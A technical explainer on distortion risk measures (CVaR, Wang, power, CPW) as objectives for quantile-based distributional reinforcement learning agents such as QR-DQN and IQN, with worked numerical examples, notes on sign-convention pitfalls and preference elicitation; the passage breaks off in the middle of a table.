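# Distortion risk measures as objectives in quantile-based reinforcement learning

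## Return distributions, quantiles and distorted expectations

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a board or a level of stock in a warehouse, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of all rewards from a given state and action onward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return.

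Rewards and transitions between states are usually random, so the return is too. Standard algorithms keep only its mean and choose the action that maximizes it. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that such an agent is indifferent between a certain 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200, whereas a firm close to bankruptcy has good reason to care which it gets.

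Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return. A distortion risk measure reduces that distribution to a single number for ranking actions, giving bad outcomes (or good ones) more weight than their probabilities alone would.

### Quantiles and the lower tail

The quantile function, written F⁻¹, takes a level τ between 0 and 1 and gives the value that the return stays at or below with probability τ. Where the distribution has jumps, this means the smallest value y for which the chance of a return of y or less reaches τ. At τ = 0.5 it gives the median. Here are the quantiles of two invented actions, each with five equally likely returns:

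| Level τ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady action | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Volatile action | −10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 10 |

The means agree, and so do the medians. The actions differ away from the middle, and for a cautious agent the important part is the lower tail, the worst outcomes at levels near 0, where one action gives 8 and the other −10. (Some studies count costs, for which lower is better, and then the bad tail is the upper one.)

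The levels in the table are the midpoints of five equal slices of probability. QR-DQN, one of the two main agents in this field, stores its estimate of the return this way, as a fixed number of equally weighted values per action. The average of the five values is exactly the mean for the invented actions, but it would only approximate the mean for a smooth distribution.

### The distributional Bellman equation

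An agent cannot wait for every return to play out before it learns anything. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets round this with the Bellman equation, under which the mean return of an action equals the mean reward plus γ times the mean return from the next state and action. A similar equation holds for whole distributions. In the form given by Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, it reads

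Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′)

Z(s, a) is the random return from state s and action a, R(s, a) is the random reward, S′ is the next state, and A′ is the action the policy picks there. The sign =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same distribution. The distribution of Z(s, a) is therefore the distribution of the return from the next state and action, shrunk towards zero by the factor γ, shifted by the reward, and mixed over all possible rewards and next states.

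Suppose an action gives a reward of 2 and then leads to one of two states with equal probability. The first state is worth exactly 10, and the second is worth 0 or 20 with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the return is 11 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 20 a quarter of the time. The ordinary Bellman equation gives 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which is the correct mean but doesn't show that the agent may end up with 2.

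Bellemare and his co-authors measure the distance between two distributions by the gap between their quantile functions (the Wasserstein distance). They prove that, for a fixed policy, applying the right-hand side of the equation to any two sets of guesses at the return distributions multiplies the largest such distance between them by at most γ. Repeated application therefore converges to the true return distributions.

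When the agent improves its policy as it learns, however, a small estimation error can cause a large error in the predicted return distribution. In an example from the same paper, the last decision is between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives a return of 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability. If ε = 0.01 and the agent underestimates the gamble's return by 0.02, the gamble's estimated mean is −0.01 and the agent picks the certain 0. One step earlier, leaving discounting aside, it predicts a return of exactly 0 where the best policy would give 1.01 or −0.99, so an error of 0.02 has become an error of 1. The means still converge to their optimal values, so this does little harm to an agent that uses only the means. It matters when the learned distribution is used to estimate the tail, because two actions with almost the same mean can have very different tails.

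Storing return distributions is also a problem. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the space of distributions is infinite-dimensional, so practical algorithms have to use approximations. Quantiles are one such approximation, and they suit risk measures well.

### Distorted expectations

The mean is the average of all the quantiles, each with the same weight. A distorted expectation is an average of the same quantiles with other weights. A weighting function h sets them: it increases from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1, and h(v) is the total weight on the worst fraction v of outcomes. In symbols,

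ρₕ(Z) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(v) dh(v)

and if h is smooth, the quantile at level v simply gets the weight h′(v), the slope of h there. With h(v) = v every slope is 1 and the formula gives back the mean.

The distortion h(v) = 1 − (1 − v)² gives the average of the worse of two independent draws. On five equally likely outcomes, it puts weights of 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04, from the worst to the best. The steady action in the table then scores 9.2 and the volatile one 2.8. Using h(v) = v² instead gives the average of the better of two draws. This reverses the weights and changes the scores to 10.8 and 17.2. A concave h, steep near 0, makes the agent risk-averse, while a convex one makes it risk-seeking.

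IQN, the other main agent, reweights by sampling. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018), the agent draws τ uniformly between 0 and 1, reads the quantile at level β(τ), and averages over many draws. The sampling map β is the inverse of h. In the worse-of-two-draws example, β(0.5) is about 0.29, so half of the draws land in the worst 29 per cent of outcomes.

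### Expected utility and Yaari's dual theory

Expected utility theory is an older way to describe risk aversion than reweighting probabilities. It leaves the probabilities unchanged and assigns each return z a utility u(z), and the agent ranks actions by their mean utility. The agent is risk-averse if u is concave, so that each further unit of return adds less utility than the one before.

The theory rests on a few axioms about preferences, of which independence is the relevant one here. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. Independence requires that, for any third prospect Z, the agent also prefers getting X with probability α and Z otherwise to getting Y with probability α and Z otherwise.

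Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, replaces this requirement about mixing probabilities with one about mixing payments. If the agent prefers X to Y, it must also prefer a fraction α of X's payment plus 1 − α of Z's to the same combination of Y and Z. The combination must average the quantile functions, so that the best outcome of X goes with the best of Z and the worst with the worst. Variables that line up in this way are comonotonic, which *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) explains as moving in the same direction, leaving the least room for hedging. For example, the axiom covers half a share in each of two bets that pay 200 if the same coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, a combination that still pays 0 or 200. It does not cover half a share in a bet on heads and half in a bet on tails, which pays 100 whatever happens.

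This axiom and four milder ones (two prospects with the same distribution are equally good, any two prospects are comparable, small changes have small effects, and more is better) imply that the agent ranks prospects by a distorted expectation. EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, a page in an online economics handbook, gives the result in Yaari's own form, which applies a function f to the probability of getting more than t. The two forms match when h(v) = 1 − f(1 − v). A concave h therefore corresponds to a convex f, so copying a formula from one convention into the other without converting it can make a risk-averse agent risk-seeking.

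Expected utility and distorted expectations can both express caution, but multiplying every payoff by the same positive number can change an agent's choice only under expected utility. "Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning" therefore goes too far in calling the two approaches "fundamentally equivalent". Suppose an agent chooses between 40 for certain and a coin flip for 0 or 100, with a concave utility that counts every unit up to 100 in full and every unit beyond it at half. The flip has an expected utility of 50 and the certain payment has a utility of 40, so the agent takes the flip. If all the payoffs double, the certain 80 has a utility of 80 and the flip for 0 or 200 has an expected utility of half of 150, or 75, so the agent takes the certain payment.

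A distortion agent cannot do this. Doubling every outcome doubles every quantile, hence every weighted average of quantiles, and the ranking stays as it was. With the worse-of-two-draws weighting the comparison is 40 against 25 before the doubling and 80 against 50 after it. Adding the same constant to every outcome changes nothing either. Safra and Segal, in *Constant Risk Aversion, The Dual Theory, and the Gini Inequality Index*, call the two properties together constant risk aversion. (Some concave utilities, the square root among them, also survive doubling, but the square root does not survive the added constant.)

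An objective with a fixed distortion ranks actions the same way when the rewards change units, which is convenient. But if doubling a loss means ruin, a designer would want the agent to become more careful as the stakes rise, and a fixed distortion does not produce this behaviour.

The same example shows a consequence of giving up independence. The worse-of-two-draws agent values the certain 40 at 40 and the flip at 25, so it prefers the certain 40. Now suppose that another coin is tossed first. On heads the agent receives 100, and on tails it chooses between the certain 40 and the flip. Before the first coin lands, planning to take the certain 40 is worth 55 and planning to take the flip is worth 56.25, so the agent plans to gamble. Once the coin lands tails, it prefers the certain 40. An expected-utility agent never reverses its preference in this way. In reinforcement learning, where outcomes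 are subject to chance at every step, the reversal raises the question of whether to apply a distortion once to the whole episode or afresh at each step.

People's violations of the independence axiom, most famously in the Allais paradox, support the dual theory less than they seem to, although they were part of its original appeal. According to EconPort, the theory creates its own anomalies, the exact reverse of those under expected utility. In *Comonotonic Independence*, Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994) tested the weaker axiom, which applies only to comonotonic prospects, on a broader range of choices than the classic paradoxes. They were surprised to find that it described people's choices no better than full independence did. The case for a distortion in an artificial agent therefore has to rest on the behaviour the designer wants, and resemblance to human choice adds little.

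### Randomness is not ignorance

A return distribution describes how much outcomes vary, not how well anyone knows that distribution. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos stress this distinction. Dabney and his colleagues also stress it in both later papers, where they call the variation intrinsic uncertainty and the lack of knowledge parametric uncertainty.

The spread of an action's returns is different from the agent's uncertainty about their distribution. A fair coin flip for 0 or 200 has a wide distribution even after ten thousand observed flips have left little doubt about the odds. An action that always returns 10 has a distribution of a single point, but an agent that has tried it once has very little evidence for that. A risk-averse distortion penalises the coin flip for its spread but has no built-in penalty for the lack of evidence about the other action.

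A distortion protects against bad outcomes only as far as the learned quantiles include them, so it can fail badly where caution matters most. Suppose an action loses 1,000 once in a thousand tries on average, and the agent has tried it fifty times. There is about a 95 per cent chance that the agent has never seen the loss. If it hasn't, an estimate based only on those fifty returns leaves the loss out, and no weighting function, however steep near zero, can put weight on it.

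### A short history

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos trace the study of the whole return distribution to Jaquette in 1973, Sobel in 1982 and White in 1988. Learning algorithms came much later, and the first ones addressed risk. *Nonparametric return distribution approximation for RL*, from 2010, extends the Bellman equation to cumulative distributions, represents them with particles, and applies this to conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2012) extend the equation to probability densities in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, which also dates from 2010 but was posted later, and use a quantile of the return as the risk criterion.

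In the 2017 revival, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos instead wanted better scores. Their agent C51, which learns probabilities for a fixed grid of possible returns, beat earlier agents on Atari video games while still choosing actions by their mean return. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. QR-DQN also chose actions by their mean return. IQN followed in 2018 with a network that takes the quantile level as an input, and its developers used it to test distorted objectives on the same games. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) is a textbook on the theory.

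## Choosing a distortion and computing its value

A designer who wants a cautious agent must choose a weighting function h, usually from one of four families. Dabney and colleagues tried all four in IQN. They wrote each one as a sampling map β, and the table adds its inverse, h. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The last column gives the weight on a worst outcome with probability 0.001.

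| Distortion | β(τ) | h(v) | Weight on a 1-in-1,000 worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR(α) | ατ | v/α up to v = α, then 1 | 0.010 for α = 0.1 |
| Wang(η) | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) | Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − η) | 0.0096 for η = −0.75 |
| Pow(η), η < 0 | 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1−η)) | 1 − (1 − v)^(1−η) | 0.0030 for η = −2 |
| Pow(η), η ≥ 0 | τ^(1/(1+η)) | v^(1+η) | practically 0 for η = 2 |
| CPW(η) | τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η) | no simple formula | 0.00006 for η = 0.71 |

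Conditional value at risk, CVaR(α), is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. It gives quantiles below level α a weight of 1/α and those above it zero weight. To compute it, IQN only has to draw τ between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

The Wang distortion is named after Wang, whom *Distortion risk measures of step-weighted distribution* (2026) credits with defining the class of distortion risk measures, based on Yaari's theory. It shifts every quantile level by the same amount, η, on the scale of the normal distribution. If the returns are normally distributed, the score is exactly the mean plus η standard deviations, so Wang(−0.75) subtracts three quarters of a standard deviation from the mean. A positive η makes the agent risk-seeking.

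The power distortion, Pow, is easiest to understand when its parameter is a whole number. Pow(−1) is the worse-of-two-draws weighting from the previous section, Pow(−2) gives the expected value of the worst of three draws, and Pow(2) gives the expected value of the best of three. Because Pow(−2) uses only three draws, it never gives a disaster more than three times its probability, however rare the disaster is, whereas Wang's multiplier keeps growing as the disaster gets rarer.

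Cumulative probability weighting (CPW) comes from prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles. Dabney and colleagues set its parameter η to 0.71, the value that Wu and Gonzalez found in 1996 to match human subjects most closely. The way IQN uses the CPW formula reverses its effect.

### A gamble with one bad outcome

Suppose an agent can have 4 for certain or take a gamble with ten equally likely returns: −10, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The gamble has a mean of 4.6, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. These are the weights and scores under four cautious objectives (the example is invented, and the numbers follow from the formulas above):

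| Return | −10 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR(0.1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| CVaR(0.4) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Pow(−2) | 0.271 | 0.217 | 0.169 | 0.127 | 0.091 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.79 |
| Wang(−0.75) | 0.298 | 0.166 | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.75 |

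All four rank the certain 4 above the gamble. Mild risk aversion is enough for this, since a CVaR agent rejects the gamble at any α below 0.875.

CVaR(0.4), Pow(−2) and Wang(−0.75) give the gamble nearly the same score, but their scores differ more when its best or worst return changes. If the best return rises from 9 to 99, CVaR(0.4) still gives 0.75, Pow(−2) gives 0.88 and Wang(−0.75) gives 2.65. If instead the worst return falls from −10 to −100, the scores are −21.75, −23.6 and −26.0, respectively. Wang's score changes most in both cases because it puts more weight than the others on the best and worst returns of this gamble.

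CVaR(α) ignores every quantile above α. CVaR(0.1) would still score the gamble at −10 if the other nine returns were all 900. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) object to CVaR because the agent learns a whole distribution and then ignores most of it when it acts. Wang gives every quantile some weight, although Dabney and colleagues describe its weight on the highest quantiles as vanishingly small.

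CVaR is easy to interpret but ignores returns outside the lower tail. A designer can address this by averaging CVaR with the mean, and the result is still a distorted expectation. Another option is to use the risk measure as a constraint. Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization*, note that applications typically do this, for example by maximizing the mean return while keeping CVaR above some floor.

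### Concave weights and coherence

In the cautious rows of the table, the weights never rise from a worse outcome to a better one. Since the weights are the slope of h, this is equivalent to h being concave. Any concave h gives a gamble a score at or below its mean, and spreading the outcomes further apart around the same mean never raises the score. With a convex h, such as Pow(2), the score is at or above the mean, and spreading the outcomes in this way never lowers it.

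Whether a distorted expectation is coherent, in the sense used in financial theory, also depends on whether h is concave. Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth (2025), in *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, list the four properties that coherence requires. Translated from losses to returns, the first is that an action whose return is never lower than another's never scores lower. The second is that adding a constant to the return adds it to the score, and the third is that doubling the return doubles the score. The fourth is that the combined score of two returns is at least the sum of their separate scores. Every distorted expectation has the first three properties, but the fourth holds only for a concave h. *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* (2021) states the same condition for losses, which is that the measure is coherent if and only if the weight never falls as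 the loss gets larger.

A single quantile, which finance calls value at risk, is not coherent. Take two independent bets, each of which loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise pays 0. The quantile at level 0.05 is 0 for each bet but −100 for their sum, because together they lose at least 100 with probability 0.078. Coherence requires the pair to score no worse than the sum of the separate scores. CVaR(0.05) meets this requirement here, since each bet scores −80 and the pair scores about −103, which is better than −160.

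How much this matters depends on the task. *Every minute counts* (2026), which trains a wind farm controller, chooses CVaR, citing this advantage over value at risk. An agent that chooses one action at a time and never adds up separate risks has less use for the combining property, but it still benefits from a concave h, because extra spread around the same mean can't improve an action's value.

The term "spectral risk measure" usually means a weighted average of quantiles whose weights never increase as outcomes improve, which makes the distortion concave. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it more broadly for any distortion whose weights have a density, so a measure called spectral isn't necessarily coherent. Every risk measure with a concave distortion is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. For instance, Pow(−1) averages CVaR(α) over all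 α between 0 and 1, with weight density 2α.

In a formula copied from a paper, the function may act on the probability of getting more than x, as Yaari's does, and x may be a loss instead of a return. These are the shapes that make an agent cautious:

| The function acts on | Returns | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of x or less | concave | convex |
| Probability of more than x | convex | concave |

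Within a few lines, Jiang and colleagues write that a convex function models risk aversion, which is correct for returns, and that a concave one gives a coherent measure, which is correct for losses. Pachal and colleagues plot the function 1 − (1 − t)², which is Pow(−1) in the convention used here, and apply it to the probability of getting more than x. For rewards, this gives the expected value of the better of two independent draws, so an agent that maximizes it is risk-seeking, even though the measure is coherent for losses.

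### The weights are the inverse of the sampling map

IQN adds a trap of its own. The agent's score for an action is the average of F⁻¹(β(τ)) over uniform draws of τ. To see which weights this implies, substitute v = β(τ), so that τ = β⁻¹(v):

∫₀¹ F⁻¹(β(τ)) dτ = ∫ F⁻¹(v) dβ⁻¹(v)

The weighting function is therefore h = β⁻¹. This also follows without calculus, because the weight on the worst fraction v is the probability that β(τ) ≤ v, which is the probability that τ ≤ β⁻¹(v). But Dabney and colleagues write the integral with dβ, as if β itself were the weighting function.

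CVaR shows that the version with the inverse is right. With β(τ) = ατ, the inverse is v/α up to v = α, and the integral is the average of the quantiles below α, which is the definition of CVaR. Using dβ instead gives α times the ordinary mean. For the gamble above, this would change CVaR(0.1) from −10 to 0.46 and Wang(−0.75) from 0.75 to 6.91, making the cautious Wang objective risk-seeking.

The error affects only the formula in the text. The action rule in the same paper averages quantiles at β(τ), so an agent built from that rule gets the intended CVaR, Wang and Pow measures. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) gives the maps for these three as h⁻¹(τ), which agrees with the derivation. Its printed line for CPW repeats the Wang formula, so it can't be used to check the CPW map. Rawat instead uses β for the density h′(1 − τ) from which the agent draws its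 quantile levels.

The sampling map β is the inverse of the weighting function h, and the inverse of an increasing concave function is convex. A risk-averse agent therefore has a concave h and a convex β. Dabney and colleagues say that concavity goes with risk aversion, which is true for h but not for β.

### How CPW changes sides

The mix-up is harmless for CVaR, Wang and Pow as long as the code uses the sampling rule, because Dabney and colleagues wrote those formulas as sampling maps. CPW originated in prospect theory as a weighting function, which acts directly on probabilities. It is steep near 0 and 1 and flat in between, so rare outcomes at both ends get more weight than their probability. Jiang and colleagues also describe prospect theory as giving extra consideration to both tails.

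IQN puts the same formula in the place of β. Levels near the ends then move towards the middle: a draw of τ = 0.1 reads the quantile at 0.17, and a draw of 0.9 reads the one at 0.79. The tails get less weight than their probability. Here is the gamble again, with η = 0.71 in both rows:

| Return | −10 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As weights h | 0.166 | 0.089 | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.106 | 0.212 | 3.94 |
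| As sampling map β | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.147 | 0.153 | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 5.15 |

The agent's choice depends on how the formula is used. With the formula as weights, the gamble scores 3.94 and the agent takes the certain 4. With the formula as IQN's sampling map, the gamble scores 5.15, more than its mean of 4.6, and the agent gambles. The weights on the bad outcome differ by a larger factor as that outcome gets rarer. The worst 1 per cent of outcomes gets a weight of about 3.6 per cent when the formula supplies the weights and 0.16 per cent when it is the sampling map.

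Dabney and colleagues confirm the reversal when they remark, about a plot of the distorted distributions, that CPW(0.71) reduces the impact of the tails. They group it with Norm(3), which also favours the middle because it averages three uniform draws to get each quantile level. Although they introduce CPW(0.71) as the setting that best matches human subjects, their results for it don't show how an agent with human-like attitudes to risk would perform, because people overweight rare disasters and this agent gives them almost no weight.

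Even with the weights the right way round, a single function h simplifies prospect theory. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) sets out the full version. A value function first converts each outcome into a subjective gain or loss relative to a reference point. One distortion, g₁, then weights the losses, counting from the worst outcome upwards, and another, g₂, weights the gains, counting from the best downwards. The two distortions combine into one weighting function only if g₁(t) = 1 − g₂(1 − t), and the result is a plain distorted expectation only if the value function is also a straight line.

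With 0 as the reference point, a linear value function, and CPW(0.71) for both gains and losses, the gamble's −10 keeps its weight of 0.166. The weight on the 9 drops from 0.212 to 0.166 because the probabilities of gains now accumulate from the highest outcome down. The score is 3.42, so the agent still refuses the gamble.

To give IQN the prospect-theory weights, the agent has to evaluate quantiles at levels given by the inverse of the CPW formula. The inverse has no closed form, but a program can compute it numerically once and store it in a table. A simpler method is to keep a fixed grid of levels and weight the quantiles at those levels.

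### From learned quantiles to a score

On a grid, the unit interval splits into N equal slices, and the agent takes one quantile from the middle of each. The score is the sum of those quantiles, each multiplied by the increase of h across its slice:

score = Σ [h(i/N) − h((i−1)/N)] × F⁻¹((2i−1)/(2N)), for i = 1 to N

QR-DQN already stores its quantiles in this form, and IQN can produce them from the midpoints. Zhang, Chang and colleagues use the same midpoints for IQN and allow any non-negative weights that sum to 1. Taking the increase of h is safer than multiplying by the slope of h, because CPW's slope is infinite at both ends.

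The quantile grid has to be fine enough to represent the tail. With 200 quantiles, CVaR(0.1) averages the lowest 20. With only five, all the weight falls on the lowest one, which sits at level 0.1, the upper edge of the tail that CVaR is supposed to average. The estimate is therefore too high whenever some returns in the tail fall below that quantile.

The original IQN averages K random draws instead of using a grid. Dabney and colleagues fixed K at 32 after an informal check suggested that the number made little difference, but it can matter a lot in a close decision. A risk-neutral agent that has the gamble's exact quantile function and averages 32 random draws wrongly takes the certain payment about a quarter of the time. The gamble's mean is 4.6, but the average falls below 4 when the −10 comes up too often in the sample. With 32 evenly spaced levels, three hit the −10, the estimated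 mean is about 4.7, and the agent always chooses correctly. Random levels may help exploration during training, but there is little reason to keep them in a finished agent that has to be cautious.

### Setting the parameter

None of this determines how cautious the agent should be, and many studies simply adopt a level. Wu and colleagues, for example, use CVaR(0.05) by default in their experiments and examine other distortions separately.

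In their review of robot navigation, Zhang, Chang and colleagues find several other ways of choosing the CVaR level. Some developers fix one level for deployment according to how conservative they want the robot to be. Some draw one level at random for each training episode, so that a single network learns to act at many levels. Others adjust the level while the robot moves, for example lowering α as obstacles get closer or as the predicted lower tail suggests more uncertainty.

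If the level is adjusted, it should be the same for all the actions under comparison. *Distortion risk measures of step-weighted distribution* notes that the theory assumes a distortion function that does not depend on the distribution it is applied to. If the level depends only on the state, every action in that state still gets the same weights. But suppose the level is set separately for each action, with CVaR(0.5) for actions with a standard deviation above 10 and the mean for the rest. An action that returns 0 or 10 on a coin flip then scores 5, while an action that returns 0 or 30 on the same flip scores 0, even though it never returns less.

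Zhang, Chang and colleagues prefer not to choose a level. They treat the right weights as unknown, and their agent scores each action by the least favourable weighting in a set of plausible ones. In their simulations this led to fewer collisions and more completed tasks. However, they still have to choose the size of the set. Like α, it controls how much weight goes to the lowest quantiles, because the least favourable weighting shifts weight there as far as the set allows.

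A designer can also ask the person responsible which certain payment would be just as good as the ten-outcome gamble. An answer of about 0.75 suggests CVaR(0.4), Pow(−2) or Wang(−0.75). The designer can then raise the best return to 99 and ask again. An unchanged answer of 0.75 fits CVaR, while 2.65 fits Wang. These answers tie the parameter to a choice that somebody endorses, although people contradict themselves and two answers are weak evidence in a safety-critical setting.

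### Eliciting a person's distortion

*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) turns such questioning into an algorithm that tolerates inconsistent answers. The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate distortions and treats them as equally probable. In each round, the person chooses between two gambles, such as two portfolios described by their loss quantiles. The algorithm usually picks the question that best separates the two leading candidates, and occasionally one that separates a random pair.

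After the answer, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each candidate that predicted it by 0.55 and the probability of each candidate that predicted the opposite by 0.45, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. These numbers follow from the cautious assumption that the person picks the option they really prefer at least 55 per cent of the time. One answer therefore changes the odds between two disagreeing candidates by a factor of only 1.22, and moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes 23 more answers in favour than against. If every question separates the two candidates, reaching those odds takes about 29 questions on average for someone who answers in line with their preference 90 per cent of the time, and about 115 for someone who does so 60 per cent of the time.

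This is consistent with simulations in which Liu and colleagues built questions from the historical data of 100 stocks and had simulated investors answer them. The algorithm converged on the right candidate within roughly 100 rounds, even when the simulated investor followed their own preference only 60 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the probability of the true candidate approaches 1 exponentially fast in the number of questions. This guarantee has no practical use with the settings of their experiments, which use 19 candidates and a random pair in one round out of a hundred. The proof counts only the random rounds, and the bound is uninformative until well over a hundred billion questions have been asked, even if the person answering never errs. The evidence for the method comes from the simulations, which involved no people.

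A high final probability can also mislead. When the list omitted the investor's true distortion, the algorithm still assigned a final probability of nearly 1 to a neighbouring one. It identified an investor who cared about the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses as one who cared about the average of the worst 10 per cent. This estimate is close but not cautious enough, and the high probability does not indicate the error. The list should therefore extend past the most cautious attitude that anyone might plausibly hold.

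Zhang, Delage and Xu represent the value function and both distortions of prospect theory as piecewise linear functions, rather than choosing from a fixed list. Each answer rules out the functions that contradict it, and the method designs the next question to shrink the remaining set as much as possible. At the end, it evaluates a risk under the worst functions that are still possible. The evaluation is therefore more pessimistic when the answers leave many functions possible, whereas Liu and colleagues' algorithm always returns a single candidate. The method needs more computation because it solves a series of mixed-integer optimization problems, and it too was tested with synthetic answers.

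Both methods recover how a person actually chooses, including any tendency to overweight rare events. The designer must decide separately whether an agent acting for that person should share this tendency. If not, the designer can keep the elicited caution about losses and replace the curve with the nearest concave one.

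## Training the quantile estimates with QR-DQN and IQN

The agent has to learn the quantiles before a distortion can reweight them. QR-DQN and IQN both learn them by quantile regression. Each update compares an estimated quantile with sampled returns and moves the estimate up or down by unequal amounts.

### The quantile-regression loss

Let θ be the current estimate of the quantile at level τ, let y be a sampled return, and let u = y − θ be the error. The loss is

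ρ_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

At τ = 0.1, an estimate that is one unit too high costs 0.9, while one that is one unit too low costs 0.1. A gradient step with learning rate λ therefore raises θ by λτ when the sample lies above it and lowers θ by λ(1 − τ) when the sample lies below it. If F(θ) is the probability that a sample falls below θ, the average step is

λτ(1 − F(θ)) − λ(1 − τ)F(θ) = λ(τ − F(θ))

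The expected update to the estimate θ is positive when less than a fraction τ of the returns fall below θ and negative when more do, so the estimate settles where F(θ) = τ, which is the τ-quantile.

One action in the first section gives a reward of 2 and then leads to one of two states. Its return is 2, 11 or 20 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its quantile at level 0.1 is 2. Suppose the current estimate of that quantile is 3 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the agent reaches the state worth 10, the sampled return is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and the estimate rises by 0.5 × 0.1 to 3.05. If it reaches the other state and then receives 0, the sampled return is 2, and the estimate falls by 0.5 × 0.9 to 2.55. The estimate falls one time in four and rises otherwise, so the average change is −0.075 and the estimate drifts towards 2. If it drops below 2, every sample raises it.

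A sampled return of −1,000 would also lower the estimate by 0.45. Only the side on which the sample falls matters, not the distance.

The quantile regression loss gives weight τ to estimates that are too low and 1 − τ to estimates that are too high. In the QR-DQN paper, the sentence that introduces the formula swaps these weights. A programmer who followed that sentence would get the 0.9 quantile instead of the 0.1 quantile, and a cautious distortion would then put its weight on the best outcomes.

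The theory in the first section uses the Wasserstein distance to measure errors, but minimizing that distance directly on sampled returns gives biased estimates. The distance between a single sample and N equally weighted estimates is the average gap between them, so every estimate would move to the median. Dabney and colleagues show that the bias can remain with larger samples. The quantile loss avoids this bias. Its minimum puts the estimates at the quantiles for the midpoint levels (2i − 1)/(2N), where N equally weighted points are closest to the full distribution in 1-Wasserstein distance.

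"Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression" proves that, for a fixed policy, a Bellman update followed by the quantile projection shrinks the largest gap between two sets of quantile functions to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single set of estimates, although these need not be the exact quantiles of the true return. A small test used this method to learn 32 quantiles for a fixed policy in a grid world where wind pushes the agent north and each move has a 10 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Over 10,000 episodes, the estimates at the start state approached the distribution of returns from 1,000 simulated runs. The test did not include a neural network or a changing policy, which cause most of the difficulty in practice.

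### One QR-DQN update

Both agents modify DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games from screen images in 2015. DQN stores transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and trains on random batches of them. It keeps two copies of its network. The online network changes at every update, while the target network supplies the estimates for the next state and stays fixed until the agent copies the online weights into it. Without the target network, every update would also change the values that the online network is trained to match.

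DQN outputs one number per action. QR-DQN outputs N, and Dabney and colleagues chose N = 200 after trying 10, 50, 100 and 200 on five games. With θᵢ for the online network's quantiles and θ̄ⱼ for the target network's, one update runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′).
2. For each action in s′, average the target network's N quantiles, and let a* be the action with the highest average.
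3. Compute N targets, yⱼ = r + γθ̄ⱼ(s′, a*). If the episode ended at this step, every target is just r.
4. Compute all N² errors, uᵢⱼ = yⱼ − θᵢ(s, a).
5. Compute the loss, Σᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ ρ(uᵢⱼ), with the level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N) in ρ, and average it over the batch.
6. Adjust the online network's weights to reduce the loss, holding the targets constant.

Step 2 uses the mean because the original QR-DQN is risk-neutral, and a risk-sensitive agent may choose a* differently.

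With N = 2 the levels are 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose that the agent of the example has reached the second state, whose two quantiles are 0 and 20, so the targets are 2 and 20. Suppose also that its current estimates are 5 and 10. Each target then pushes each estimate up or down:

| Estimate | Push from target 2 | Push from target 20 | Average |
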